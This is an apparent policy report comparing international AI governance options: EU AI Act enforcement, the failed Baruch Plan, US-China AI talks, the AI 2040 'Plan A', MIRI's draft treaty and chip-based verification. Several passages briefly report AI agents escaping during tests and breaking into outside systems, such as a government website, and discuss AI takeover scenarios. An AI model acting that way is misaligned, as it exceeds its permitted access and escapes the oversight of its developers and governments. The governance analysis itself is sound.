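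On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he found the supervisors very cooperative before August, but that they now expected companies to have their documents ready. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters that the Commission had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts and monitored their models after release.

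After the escapes of AI agents that summer, the Commission wrote again to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November to ask how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen confirmed both companies had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

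Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure. Both periods start only when the company learns that its model was involved. This is a weakness in the rules, because a developer with poor monitoring can fail to notice an attack without missing the deadline.

Virkkunen described information requests as the usual first step and said that investigations could follow. By early December, the Commission was not known to have gone further than requesting information from any developer of general-purpose models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go on to evaluations, fines and market withdrawal if necessary. They also wanted the EU to be able to check what companies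 report, such as how much computing power they use. Four months is a long time in an AI race, even if it is short for a regulator that must give companies a hearing before fining them.

### Common rules, separate laboratories

The Act and the Code have mainly produced the first form of cooperation, common precautions. Safety information flows mostly from each company to the AI Office, which must keep it confidential. The Code encourages signatories to share methods for testing models and mentions agreements to exchange information about risks, but it does not require any company to give a safety discovery to a rival. The AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories, which OpenAI, Google and Microsoft joined, according to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Its fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered safety and copyright. The taskforce gives companies a regular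 place to discuss safety with a regulator present, which might appeal to American companies worried about antitrust law.

The AI Act has not led the leading developers to build AI jointly, and the single market gives them little reason to. Its purpose is to let firms from different countries compete for the same customers, and the Commission fines companies that agree not to compete. One aim of the EU's AI strategy, according to the Brussels think tank CEPS (2026), is to invest in a common open-source frontier model. This would pool European effort, but mostly to compete better with American and Chinese developers.

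CERN, Europe's best-known joint scientific project, did not need a common government. Twelve states founded the particle physics laboratory near Geneva by treaty in 1954, before the EU's predecessor, the European Economic Community, existed. Switzerland is a member of CERN but not of the EU, and the United Kingdom stayed in CERN after leaving the EU. Members contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. They work together because accelerators are too expensive for most countries to build alone.

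Frontier AI is expensive too, but CERN had an easier task in other ways. Nobody expected to get rich or win a war by finding a new particle first. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires the organization to make its results public. A joint AI project would have to keep some of its results secret, and its members would care a great deal about who controlled them. CERN also shows that a joint project can leave room for useful competition. Two teams, ATLAS and CMS, both found the Higgs boson in 2012 using separate detectors, so each result checked the other.

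### Bearing on the five conditions

The EU's experience partly supports the condition of reach. The EU has brought American companies under its rules by controlling access to customers they want. A world government could also control their buildings and computers. This matters most for a developer that keeps its best system for its own research or hopes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, since it may not care about European customers. The EU does not seem to think its reach is enough. Uuk reports that the EU is again seeking a global pact on AI, and that Virkkunen has warned that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders.

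The evidence from the EU is mixed on whether a world government would want to restrain AI developers. The EU chose to restrain them when the United States mostly had not, but national governments weakened the rules when they had companies to protect. Their main argument, that Europe would fall behind foreign rivals, would no longer apply under a world government, but many more regions would have developers to protect. Because the EU has outside competitors, its record can't show which change would have the larger effect.

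The same lobbying weakens the case that the EU meets the condition of no internal rivalry, though the rivals competed through votes and position papers, and the losing side obeyed the law. Detection looks weak as long as the Commission depends on companies to notice and report their own failures. Enforcement remains untested. The Commission can legally take a leading model off the market, but until it does so against a company that resists, nobody can be sure how much developers fear that power.

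## The failed plan for a world atomic authority, 1945 to 1949

In June 1946 the United States proposed a world authority that would own or manage every plant on Earth that could make material for an atomic bomb. It would have governed both the United States and its main rival, the Soviet Union, whereas the countries of the European Union had made peace with each other before they pooled their powers. The plan is still the most serious attempt to put a dangerous technology under a world authority. It failed within seven months, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

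### How the idea reached the United Nations

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr foresaw an arms race before anyone had built a bomb. In 1944 he urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American project and start negotiating. Bohr thought he had impressed Roosevelt, but *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) says the president mostly came away wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, also recommended international control that September. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most.

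After atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, radical ideas became official policy. People had just lived through a world war and expected atomic weapons to wipe out cities in the next one. Cambridge Blog's *Technological internationalism* (2021) describes how campaigners who had wanted an international body to control aviation turned to atomic energy. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly set it up the next month.

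### World government, or control of one technology

Albert Einstein wanted a world government, which went much further than a commission. In October 1945 he joined Senator J. William Fulbright, the novelist Thomas Mann and others in calling for a "Federal Constitution of the World", according to *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction* in Teaching Social Studies. He argued that war was inevitable as long as powerful nations were sovereign, and that the bomb had only made this old problem more urgent. If he was right, controlling one weapon would not be enough to prevent war. Scientists from the bomb project expressed a similar view in the title of a 1946 book, *One World or None*.

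According to Time's *Einstein on Politics*, Einstein wanted to entrust the secret of the bomb to a world government with the Soviet Union among its founders, rather than to the United Nations or the Soviet Union itself. The Soviets would write the first draft of its constitution, which he hoped would reduce their distrust. He feared that a world government could become a tyranny, but he feared another war more. In a 1945 article in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past, he predicted that if nations didn't agree on a world government, one power would eventually win a war and dominate the rest.

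By 1947 Einstein was also asking that voters elect UN delegates directly, by secret ballot. Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)* (2017) quotes his letter on the subject, in which he proposed a partial world government if the Soviet Union refused to join. Members would have no right to leave. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008), he admitted that this could lead to civil war.

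Officials in Washington pursued an authority for atomic energy alone, which could leave national governments in place. Its designers hoped it would create habits of cooperation that could spread to other problems, so a supporter of world government could also support this narrower plan as a first step.

### Ownership instead of inspection

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company, chaired its panel of five consultants. The panel included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb laboratory. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

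The consultants studied and unanimously rejected a plan to ban the bomb and send inspectors to check that nobody was making one. They explained why in a chapter of Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. Power station fuel and bomb material are made in nearly the same way for much of the process, so inspectors would often have to guess what a nation intended. One type of uranium plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists. The work would be too dreary to attract the experts who could do it well.

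The consultants also thought an agency that only inspected would fall behind the science, because inspectors can't look for a process they have never heard of. As long as nations ran dangerous plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give them a reason to start secret work.

They therefore proposed to take the dangerous work away from nations. A UN Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material, and do its own research on weapons. Nations could still run power stations, using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could make bombs from it. The consultants were wrong to think that denaturing could prevent this.

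Ownership makes a violation easier to recognise. If only the Authority may run a certain kind of plant, anyone else who runs one is breaking the rules, whatever they say it is for. In the worked example, this would raise *p*, the chance of catching a cheat, and lower *q*, the chance of punishing someone innocent.

The consultants thought the Authority might collapse, so they wanted to spread its plants among countries in a "strategic balance" that would leave no country with all of them. If a country seized the plants on its soil, the others would have a clear warning and could respond.

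### Baruch's plan and Gromyko's reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan. He gave private firms a larger role in mining and refining and put much more emphasis on punishment. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

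In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for anyone who illegally possessed a bomb, seized one of the Authority's plants or interfered with its work. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council could normally veto its decisions, but under his plan none of them could use the veto to protect a violator. He argued that there would be little time to debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

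Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns mines and plants | The Authority owns or manages dangerous plants, and private firms may mine and refine | Nations keep it but may not make bombs |
| Punishment | Other nations respond to a clear warning | The treaty sets penalties, with no veto | Each nation punishes violators under its own law, and the veto remains |
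| American bombs | The United States gives them up late in the transition, on a schedule to be negotiated | The United States gives them up once the control system works | The United States destroys them within three months |

Gromyko's plan was close to the simple ban that the consultants had rejected. It would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could be confident that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviets proposed it mainly for propaganda and did not expect the Americans to agree.

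### Who goes first

Baruch wanted the Authority to survey the world's uranium and thorium early on. The Soviet Union would have had to reveal its resources while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, America's ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan.

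The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had much the same problem. Its chapter on the transition, reproduced by Atomic Archive, says that if the plan broke down along the way, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This reassurance to Americans was a good way to persuade Congress, but it gave Soviet leaders a reason to refuse.

Suppose a country gains 1 if the Authority works, loses 3 if it makes its concessions first and the other side then backs out, and gets 0 if it stays out. If the other side follows through with probability *r*, going first is worth *r* − 3(1 − *r*). This is positive only if *r* is above 75%, so the country going first would need at least that much trust in the other side. Gromyko's proposal to reverse the order would have required the Americans to have that trust instead.

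Both sides could reduce the risk by taking turns making small concessions, but some concessions are hard to divide or take back. The United States could replace bombs it had destroyed, but the Soviet Union could not make the locations of its plants secret again once American generals knew them.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there may have been no level of inspection that both the United States and the Soviet Union could accept, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack.

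### The vote and the Soviet bomb

By the middle of 1946 neither the American nor the Soviet government expected much from the talks, and both kept negotiating partly for propaganda. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention was in effect a veto, because an authority without the Soviet Union could not have stopped an arms race with it.

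Both countries had continued their atomic programmes during the talks. The American stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1948 that comparing Soviet industry with American industry was like comparing an oxcart with an automobile. The Soviet test in August 1949 surprised most American planners, though Bush and Conant had predicted five years earlier that the American lead would last three or four years.

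The mistake affected the negotiations as well as the planning, because American officials who expected to keep their monopoly for many years had little reason to make concessions.

### Explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. One way to judge how much each cause mattered is to ask whether the plan would have succeeded without it.

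The dispute over the veto probably mattered least. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch could have given way on the veto without much harm to American security, but he had told the public that his position was essential. If he had conceded, the Soviet Union would still have objected to revealing its resources first.

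Some critics blame the American terms more generally. In *Atomic War or Peace* (1947), Einstein complained that the United States had made only a conditional offer, on terms that the Soviets would not accept. He did not put all the blame on Washington, though. The National Library of New Zealand's *How Prof Einstein Would Keep World Peace*, a press report on the same article, reports his prediction that the Russians would do everything they could to prevent a supranational government. The historian Shane Maddock goes further than Einstein in criticizing the American side and argues that Baruch designed the plan as obvious propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute more mixed motives to Baruch, including vanity, caution and a wish to protect private industry.

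Better terms would probably not have saved the plan, because Stalin wanted a bomb. After August 1945 he had committed himself to building one, and he thought he could catch up. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* collection show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

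The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating toward the United States. If so, the plan's failure was less overdetermined and depended more on Stalin himself. But a different Soviet leader would still have faced an American military that wanted the bomb to deter an invasion of Europe, and would have had to decide whether to let inspectors in.

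Soviet secrecy was partly a habit of Stalin's regime, which didn't want foreigners looking around. It was also a reasonable response to danger, because a list of Soviet atomic plants would show an attacker where to strike. Several American generals favoured striking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

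Distrust made each of these problems worse. The two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and the Americans had discovered Soviet spies in the bomb project. Katherine Sibley argues that the discovery of the spies damaged American trust, while Gregg Herken doubts that it had much effect on policy.

The plan seems to have failed mainly because Stalin wanted a bomb and the two sides could not agree on who would go first. This is less certain for the Soviet side, because historians know much more about how decisions were made in Washington than in Moscow.

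### Einstein and the four Soviet scientists

In 1947 four prominent Soviet scientists attacked Einstein's proposal for a world government in the Moscow magazine *New Times*. They were Alexander Frumkin, Abram Ioffe, Nikolai Semyonov and Sergei Vavilov, the president of the Academy of Sciences. The Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists, which Einstein had founded with the physicist Leo Szilard, reprinted their letter with his reply as *Doctor Einstein's Mistaken Notions and A Reply to the Soviet Scientists* (1948).

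In their letter, the four scientists argued that a world government would be a cover for domination by the capitalist powers. They thought direct elections would not change this, because much of humanity still lived under colonial rule and the colonial authorities would choose the delegates. They added that the Soviet Union had fought hard for its independence and would not give it up. Nobody could publish a letter like this in Moscow against Stalin's wishes, so the letter is better evidence of the government's position than of what the four men privately believed.

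Einstein replied that he understood why repeated foreign invasions would make a country suspicious. But he found it odd that opponents of anarchy in the economy would defend it between nations. He argued that avoiding destruction had to come before the argument over capitalism and socialism.

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be "in reality, probably… American". Einstein's reply did not answer this reasonable concern. The commission's vote of ten to nothing suggests that a body with no veto would have outvoted the Soviet side. A world government that decides by majority can be democratic and still leave one bloc expecting to lose every important vote.

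Supporters of world government disagreed about what to do with a country that wouldn't join. In letters from 1948 quoted in History News Network's *Albert Einstein's letters on how to deal with the USSR*, Einstein wanted to persuade the Soviets to join voluntarily by showing them that they would benefit. The philosopher Bertrand Russell had told him in 1947 that trying to conciliate Russia was useless, and had argued elsewhere for threatening it with war.

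Their disagreement exposes a gap in Hobbes's argument that agreements need a common power to enforce them. Nobody can yet enforce the agreement that creates that power. The United States and the Soviet Union needed the Authority because they distrusted each other, and for the same reason neither would take the first risky step. Conquest could create a common power without an agreement, but it would require the kind of war that the plan was supposed to prevent.

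### The narrower regime that followed

The United Nations dissolved its Atomic Energy Commission in 1952. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts that a much weaker body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), followed in 1957, along with a series of "partial measures" against the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency inspects civilian nuclear facilities but doesn't own them.

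The most important of these measures is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognises five countries as nuclear powers. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check their nuclear material, while the five promise to negotiate toward disarmament. This bargain was easier to reach than Baruch's because it let the strongest countries keep their weapons.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today only nine do. The treaty helped, though American promises to defend allies also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb. Iraq's secret weapons programme supports the consultants' doubts about inspection. Iraq belonged to the treaty and accepted inspectors, but they did not notice the programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then gained wider powers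 to look for undeclared sites.

The regime did much less to restrain the United States and the Soviet Union, whose combined arsenals passed 60,000 warheads in the 1980s. The two countries did agree in 1972 to limit their missile launchers, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). *Cold War to Code War*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, presents these talks as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate on existential issues. The agreement was possible partly because satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without sending anyone in, which eased the conflict between inspection and security that had made the Baruch Plan so difficult.

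A similar regime for AI might therefore keep dangerous systems away from most countries while the United States and China continued to race. It could still be worth having, but it would not achieve what supporters of a world government hope for.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

The consultants' objections to inspection apply well to AI. The same model can help a company find flaws in its own software and help a hacker exploit them, so inspectors can't easily judge a developer's intentions. They would also have to keep up with the research. Baruch wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic knowledge, whereas the European AI Office began with a small staff.

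Countries would also face the problem of who goes first again. A country that opened its data centres to foreign inspectors would reveal how advanced its AI was, and might make its systems easier to steal or sabotage. A government that is ahead may also overestimate its lead, as Groves did.

Ownership of AI would be much harder to transfer to a world authority than ownership of atomic work would have been in 1946. Governments controlled nearly all atomic work then, and its commercial value was still uncertain, whereas AI belongs mostly to private companies and already brings in a great deal of money. An authority that took over the leading AI laboratories would be seizing one of the world's most valuable industries.

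AI also has no exact counterpart to uranium, whose useful deposits are rare enough that an authority could hope to control them. Anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it. Advanced chips are the closest counterpart, so some proposed AI treaties would require tracking them.

Zaidi and Dafoe mention another difference that makes AI harder to control. Once a country can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more bombs add little to its security. AI has no obvious point after which further progress stops mattering, so a country that is behind may never feel safe enough to stop.

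The United States could benefit from being the only country with the bomb, whereas the winner of an AI race might lose control of its own system. Leaders who believed this would have more reason to cooperate than Truman and Stalin had, because they would be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. But leaders in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and today's leaders have seen no AI accident that is comparable evidence of the danger.

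### Bearing on the five conditions

The atomic case shows how hard it is to bring the necessary countries under a world authority when each can refuse to join. The Authority needed the Soviet Union more than any other country except the United States, but the Soviet Union had the most reason to fear being outvoted. Einstein's partial world government would have had the same weakness as a law that covers only one of two close competitors.

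The case suggests that detection matters, and that an authority can recognise violations more easily if only it may do the dangerous work. It also gives reason to doubt that a world authority could enforce its rules against a great power. Removing the veto would have made punishment lawful, but probably no punishment short of war would have stopped a determined Soviet Union.

The plan's designers did not expect to meet the condition of no internal rivalry either, so they balanced the atomic plants among countries in case the members one day turned on each other. Because the Authority never existed, the case can't show what it would have preferred. Baruch wanted the Authority to promote atomic energy as well as control it. He also wanted it to answer to governments rather than voters, so even if it had succeeded, it would have been only a partial test of a democratic world government.

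## Agreements between the United States and China without a common government

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal some of its most valuable secrets to a new authority. The United States and China have started with commitments that demand much less. In 2026 they agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, and according to the US government they also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military actions. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, but several groups have designed agreements that would. If one of those could work, states might be able to end the race without a common government.

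### The September agreement

China's leader, Xi Jinping, made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. The two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general, while China's State Council uses "AI". Trump said Xi seemed to like the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

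Neither text defines an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The channel could still keep China from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials who had no warning might think the American government had attacked them. But the American government can only pass on what it knows, and companies may be slow to report such incidents. OpenAI took weeks to tell Australia that one of its agents had broken into a government website.

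### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, gave more detail in a speech in New York on 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the text the Treasury released. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He described the incident channel as a direct line for each country to promptly report serious incidents involving its own models.

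These plans are mostly about sharing safety information. Exchanging testing methods doesn't oblige anyone to test a model, or to withhold one that fails. Bessent said in his prepared remarks that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide" (quoted in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency gave a more general account, reported by Rediff (2026), in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

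Bessent's two phrases mean different things. A drone that chooses its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have not explained which actions count as major, how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

Monitoring would be very hard, because the same software can recommend a strike or carry one out, and a foreign inspector could not easily tell which setting an army would use in a war. Even an officer who has five seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision, at least formally. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warned in a VOA interview that commanders under pressure could come to rely on such recommendations if nobody sets clear limits.

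The Shenzhen understanding extends an earlier one. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put that statement in writing, though it had no means of verification either.

*Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying after Shenzhen that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump gave no details, and said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

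By early December the presidents were about to meet for the fourth time that year, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their armed forces were also talking more, with a meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November and one on unsafe encounters at sea in Shanghai later that month. However, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that progress on a memorandum about preventing military accidents was slow, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. If the two countries find it hard to agree on how to avoid collisions between ships, they will probably take a long time to reach an agreement on secret AI research.

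### What Washington and Beijing did not agree

The two governments did not agree to slow AI development. The Yeshiva World's *“NO ILLUSIONS”* (2026) notes that Bessent's speech contained no commitment to limit its pace. The governments also announced no inspections and no limit on the size of models or data centres.

The United States and China kept competing while they talked. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent considered the military understanding unrelated to this competition. He called Chinese models dangerous and thought the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

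Trump said in a CBS interview that he didn't mind guardrails but didn't want rules that would leave the United States far behind China, which he said had no such restrictions. He was wrong about China, which has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. But those rules mainly control chatbots' output, so Trump could reasonably doubt that they slow China's most advanced research.

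Trump is more hostile to international institutions. According to VOA, he said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, or anything that would stifle it. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the September summit that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. According to Stan, the United States also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The American position therefore leaves room for a bargain with Beijing, but Kratsios may have been ruling out an independent body with inspectors.

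In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at that year's Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the technology with developing countries. Such a body would be a form of global governance, but the proposal did not include a limit on how capable AI may become.

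Each country's position suits its place in the AI race. The United States, as the leader, has less to gain from sharing technology, while China has more to gain from rules that bind the leader. Washington would also worry that China might control an organisation in Shanghai, much as Moscow worried that the United States might control a UN atomic authority. Xi may be sincere about human control of AI, and CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* contrasts his measured tone with Trump's dismissal of fears about the technology. But Xi has not offered to let foreigners inspect Chinese laboratories.

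### A plan to wait until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the two countries go much further. Its members earlier wrote *AI 2027*, which predicted that the race would end in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* describes "Plan A", which the group recommends to governments as a way to avoid both outcomes but does not expect to happen.

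In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, a year before AI research would otherwise have become fully automated. Other countries join, and together they delay superintelligence until 2040. AI development continues slowly, and all AI research becomes public. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This openness is meant to let every government see what is happening and enforce guardrails. It would also prevent a single company from controlling the only superintelligent systems for several months, which the scenario suggests could be long enough to take over the world.

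The 2013 race model is a reason to be careful with this design, because close races are the most dangerous in that model and Plan A deliberately makes the race close. With 24 hostile teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by an average of only one twenty-fifth of the range in skill, and the chance of disaster is 96% if there are no rules. A legal minimum safety level of 0.5 lowers this to 46%, and a minimum of 0.95 lowers it to about 2%. So if governments let dozens of companies catch up, the chance of disaster depends almost entirely on how strict the guardrails are.

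In a longer race, openness makes it easier to detect a rival speeding up, an advantage the 2013 model leaves out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms could sustain restraint only if each noticed quickly when the other sped up. If all research is public, a company that suddenly stops publishing attracts attention, and its rivals can respond before it gets far ahead.

AI Futures argue that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed. This is a useful test, and few other groups have applied it to their own ideas. But a plausible story is weak evidence that a plan is likely to work, because the writers decide how each government responds. Even in AI Futures' own scenario, governments carry out the plan imperfectly and only just in time.

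### A treaty that would stop large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a stricter treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid anyone to train a model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would monitor training runs above 10²². The limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses a systemic risk, and it would rule out training another GPT-4 by the original methods. People could keep using existing models that are safe.

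Members would also have to register any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, and keep it in a monitored facility. This threshold follows from the limit on training. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while a data centre with 100,000 would need about seven hours. Inspectors can therefore ignore small clusters, but would have to watch a large one almost continuously.

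| | Plan A | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build superintelligence slowly, by 2040 | Prevent superintelligence until it can be built safely |
| Research | All AI research becomes public | Members ban research that advances toward superintelligence |
| Companies | Dozens catch up with the leaders | Companies may run existing models but not train large new ones |
| Last resort against a violator | Destroying its computing power | Sabotaging or attacking its computing power |

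The ban on research is the hardest part of MIRI's draft to enforce, because people can do research on a whiteboard. But without the ban, the limit on training would soon become ineffective. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every year. After five years, a legal training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 32 times as many operations today, which is above the EU's threshold. The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but it would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers.

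Plan A has the opposite weakness. Every improvement in method becomes public, so a government that wanted to cheat could learn how from the published papers. But it would be competing with companies that had read the same papers and were still making progress, whereas a government that cheated on MIRI's treaty would be the only one making progress.

Scher and colleagues believed their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but acknowledged that progress in AI could weaken it. They also accepted that governments lacked the political will to adopt it. The 2026 talks have not changed that, since neither government has endorsed even a temporary limit on training.

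### How inspectors could check computing power

Both designs depend on each side being able to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. Researchers usually propose starting with chips. A frontier model needs many thousands of them, and only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company. The chips can therefore be counted, although factories keep making more.

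*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how inspectors could check a declared data centre. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, in a form that the chip's owner could not alter. The developer would keep records of every training run, which inspectors could compare with the snapshots from a sample of chips. The scheme would also track chips from the factory onward, so that nobody could build up a secret stock.

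The sample can be small. Suppose a developer uses 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run, and a check on any of those chips would reveal the run. Inspectors who check 300 chips at random have a 95% chance of detecting it, whether the data centre holds 50,000 chips or 500,000.

Chips outside any declared data centre are a bigger problem. If the world had 10 million H100s and inspectors could account for 99% of them, 100,000 would still be missing, enough to exceed MIRI's limit within hours. Even 10,000 hidden chips could do about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, more than a hundred times the limit. They would use roughly 14 megawatts of electricity, about as much as a large factory, so a satellite might not pick them out. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, customs data, spies and whistleblowers to find them.

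In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) combine six largely independent verification methods. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues are optimistic about what states could eventually verify, but they warn that many of these technologies have not yet been built or thoroughly tested.

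Devices that confirm how a chip is used without revealing the AI model running on it would ease the conflict between inspection and security that helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. They might let each country monitor the other's data centres, as satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union monitor each other's missile silos. But the Chinese government would have to trust that American chips contained no hidden switch, and the American government would have to trust devices that Chinese engineers had examined closely.

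American export controls may also be making a future agreement harder to verify. Bessent told CNBC that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought Chinese chipmakers were many years behind. If they catch up, an agreement will need inspectors inside Chinese chip factories as well as records of American and Taiwanese sales. The longer China builds chips without outside records, the less certain any later count of its chips will be.

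### Deterrence by threatening data centres

A treaty has no police force, so its members have to punish violations themselves. They could begin with sanctions or a ban on chip sales. In Plan A, the countries deliberately enter what AI Futures call "mutually assured compute destruction". As with nuclear deterrence, each side could destroy the other's AI computing power and would know that its own was equally vulnerable.

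In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state which tried to dominate the world through AI would provoke its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and, if that failed, by bombing data centres. They think the threat of sabotage largely exists already, without a treaty. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

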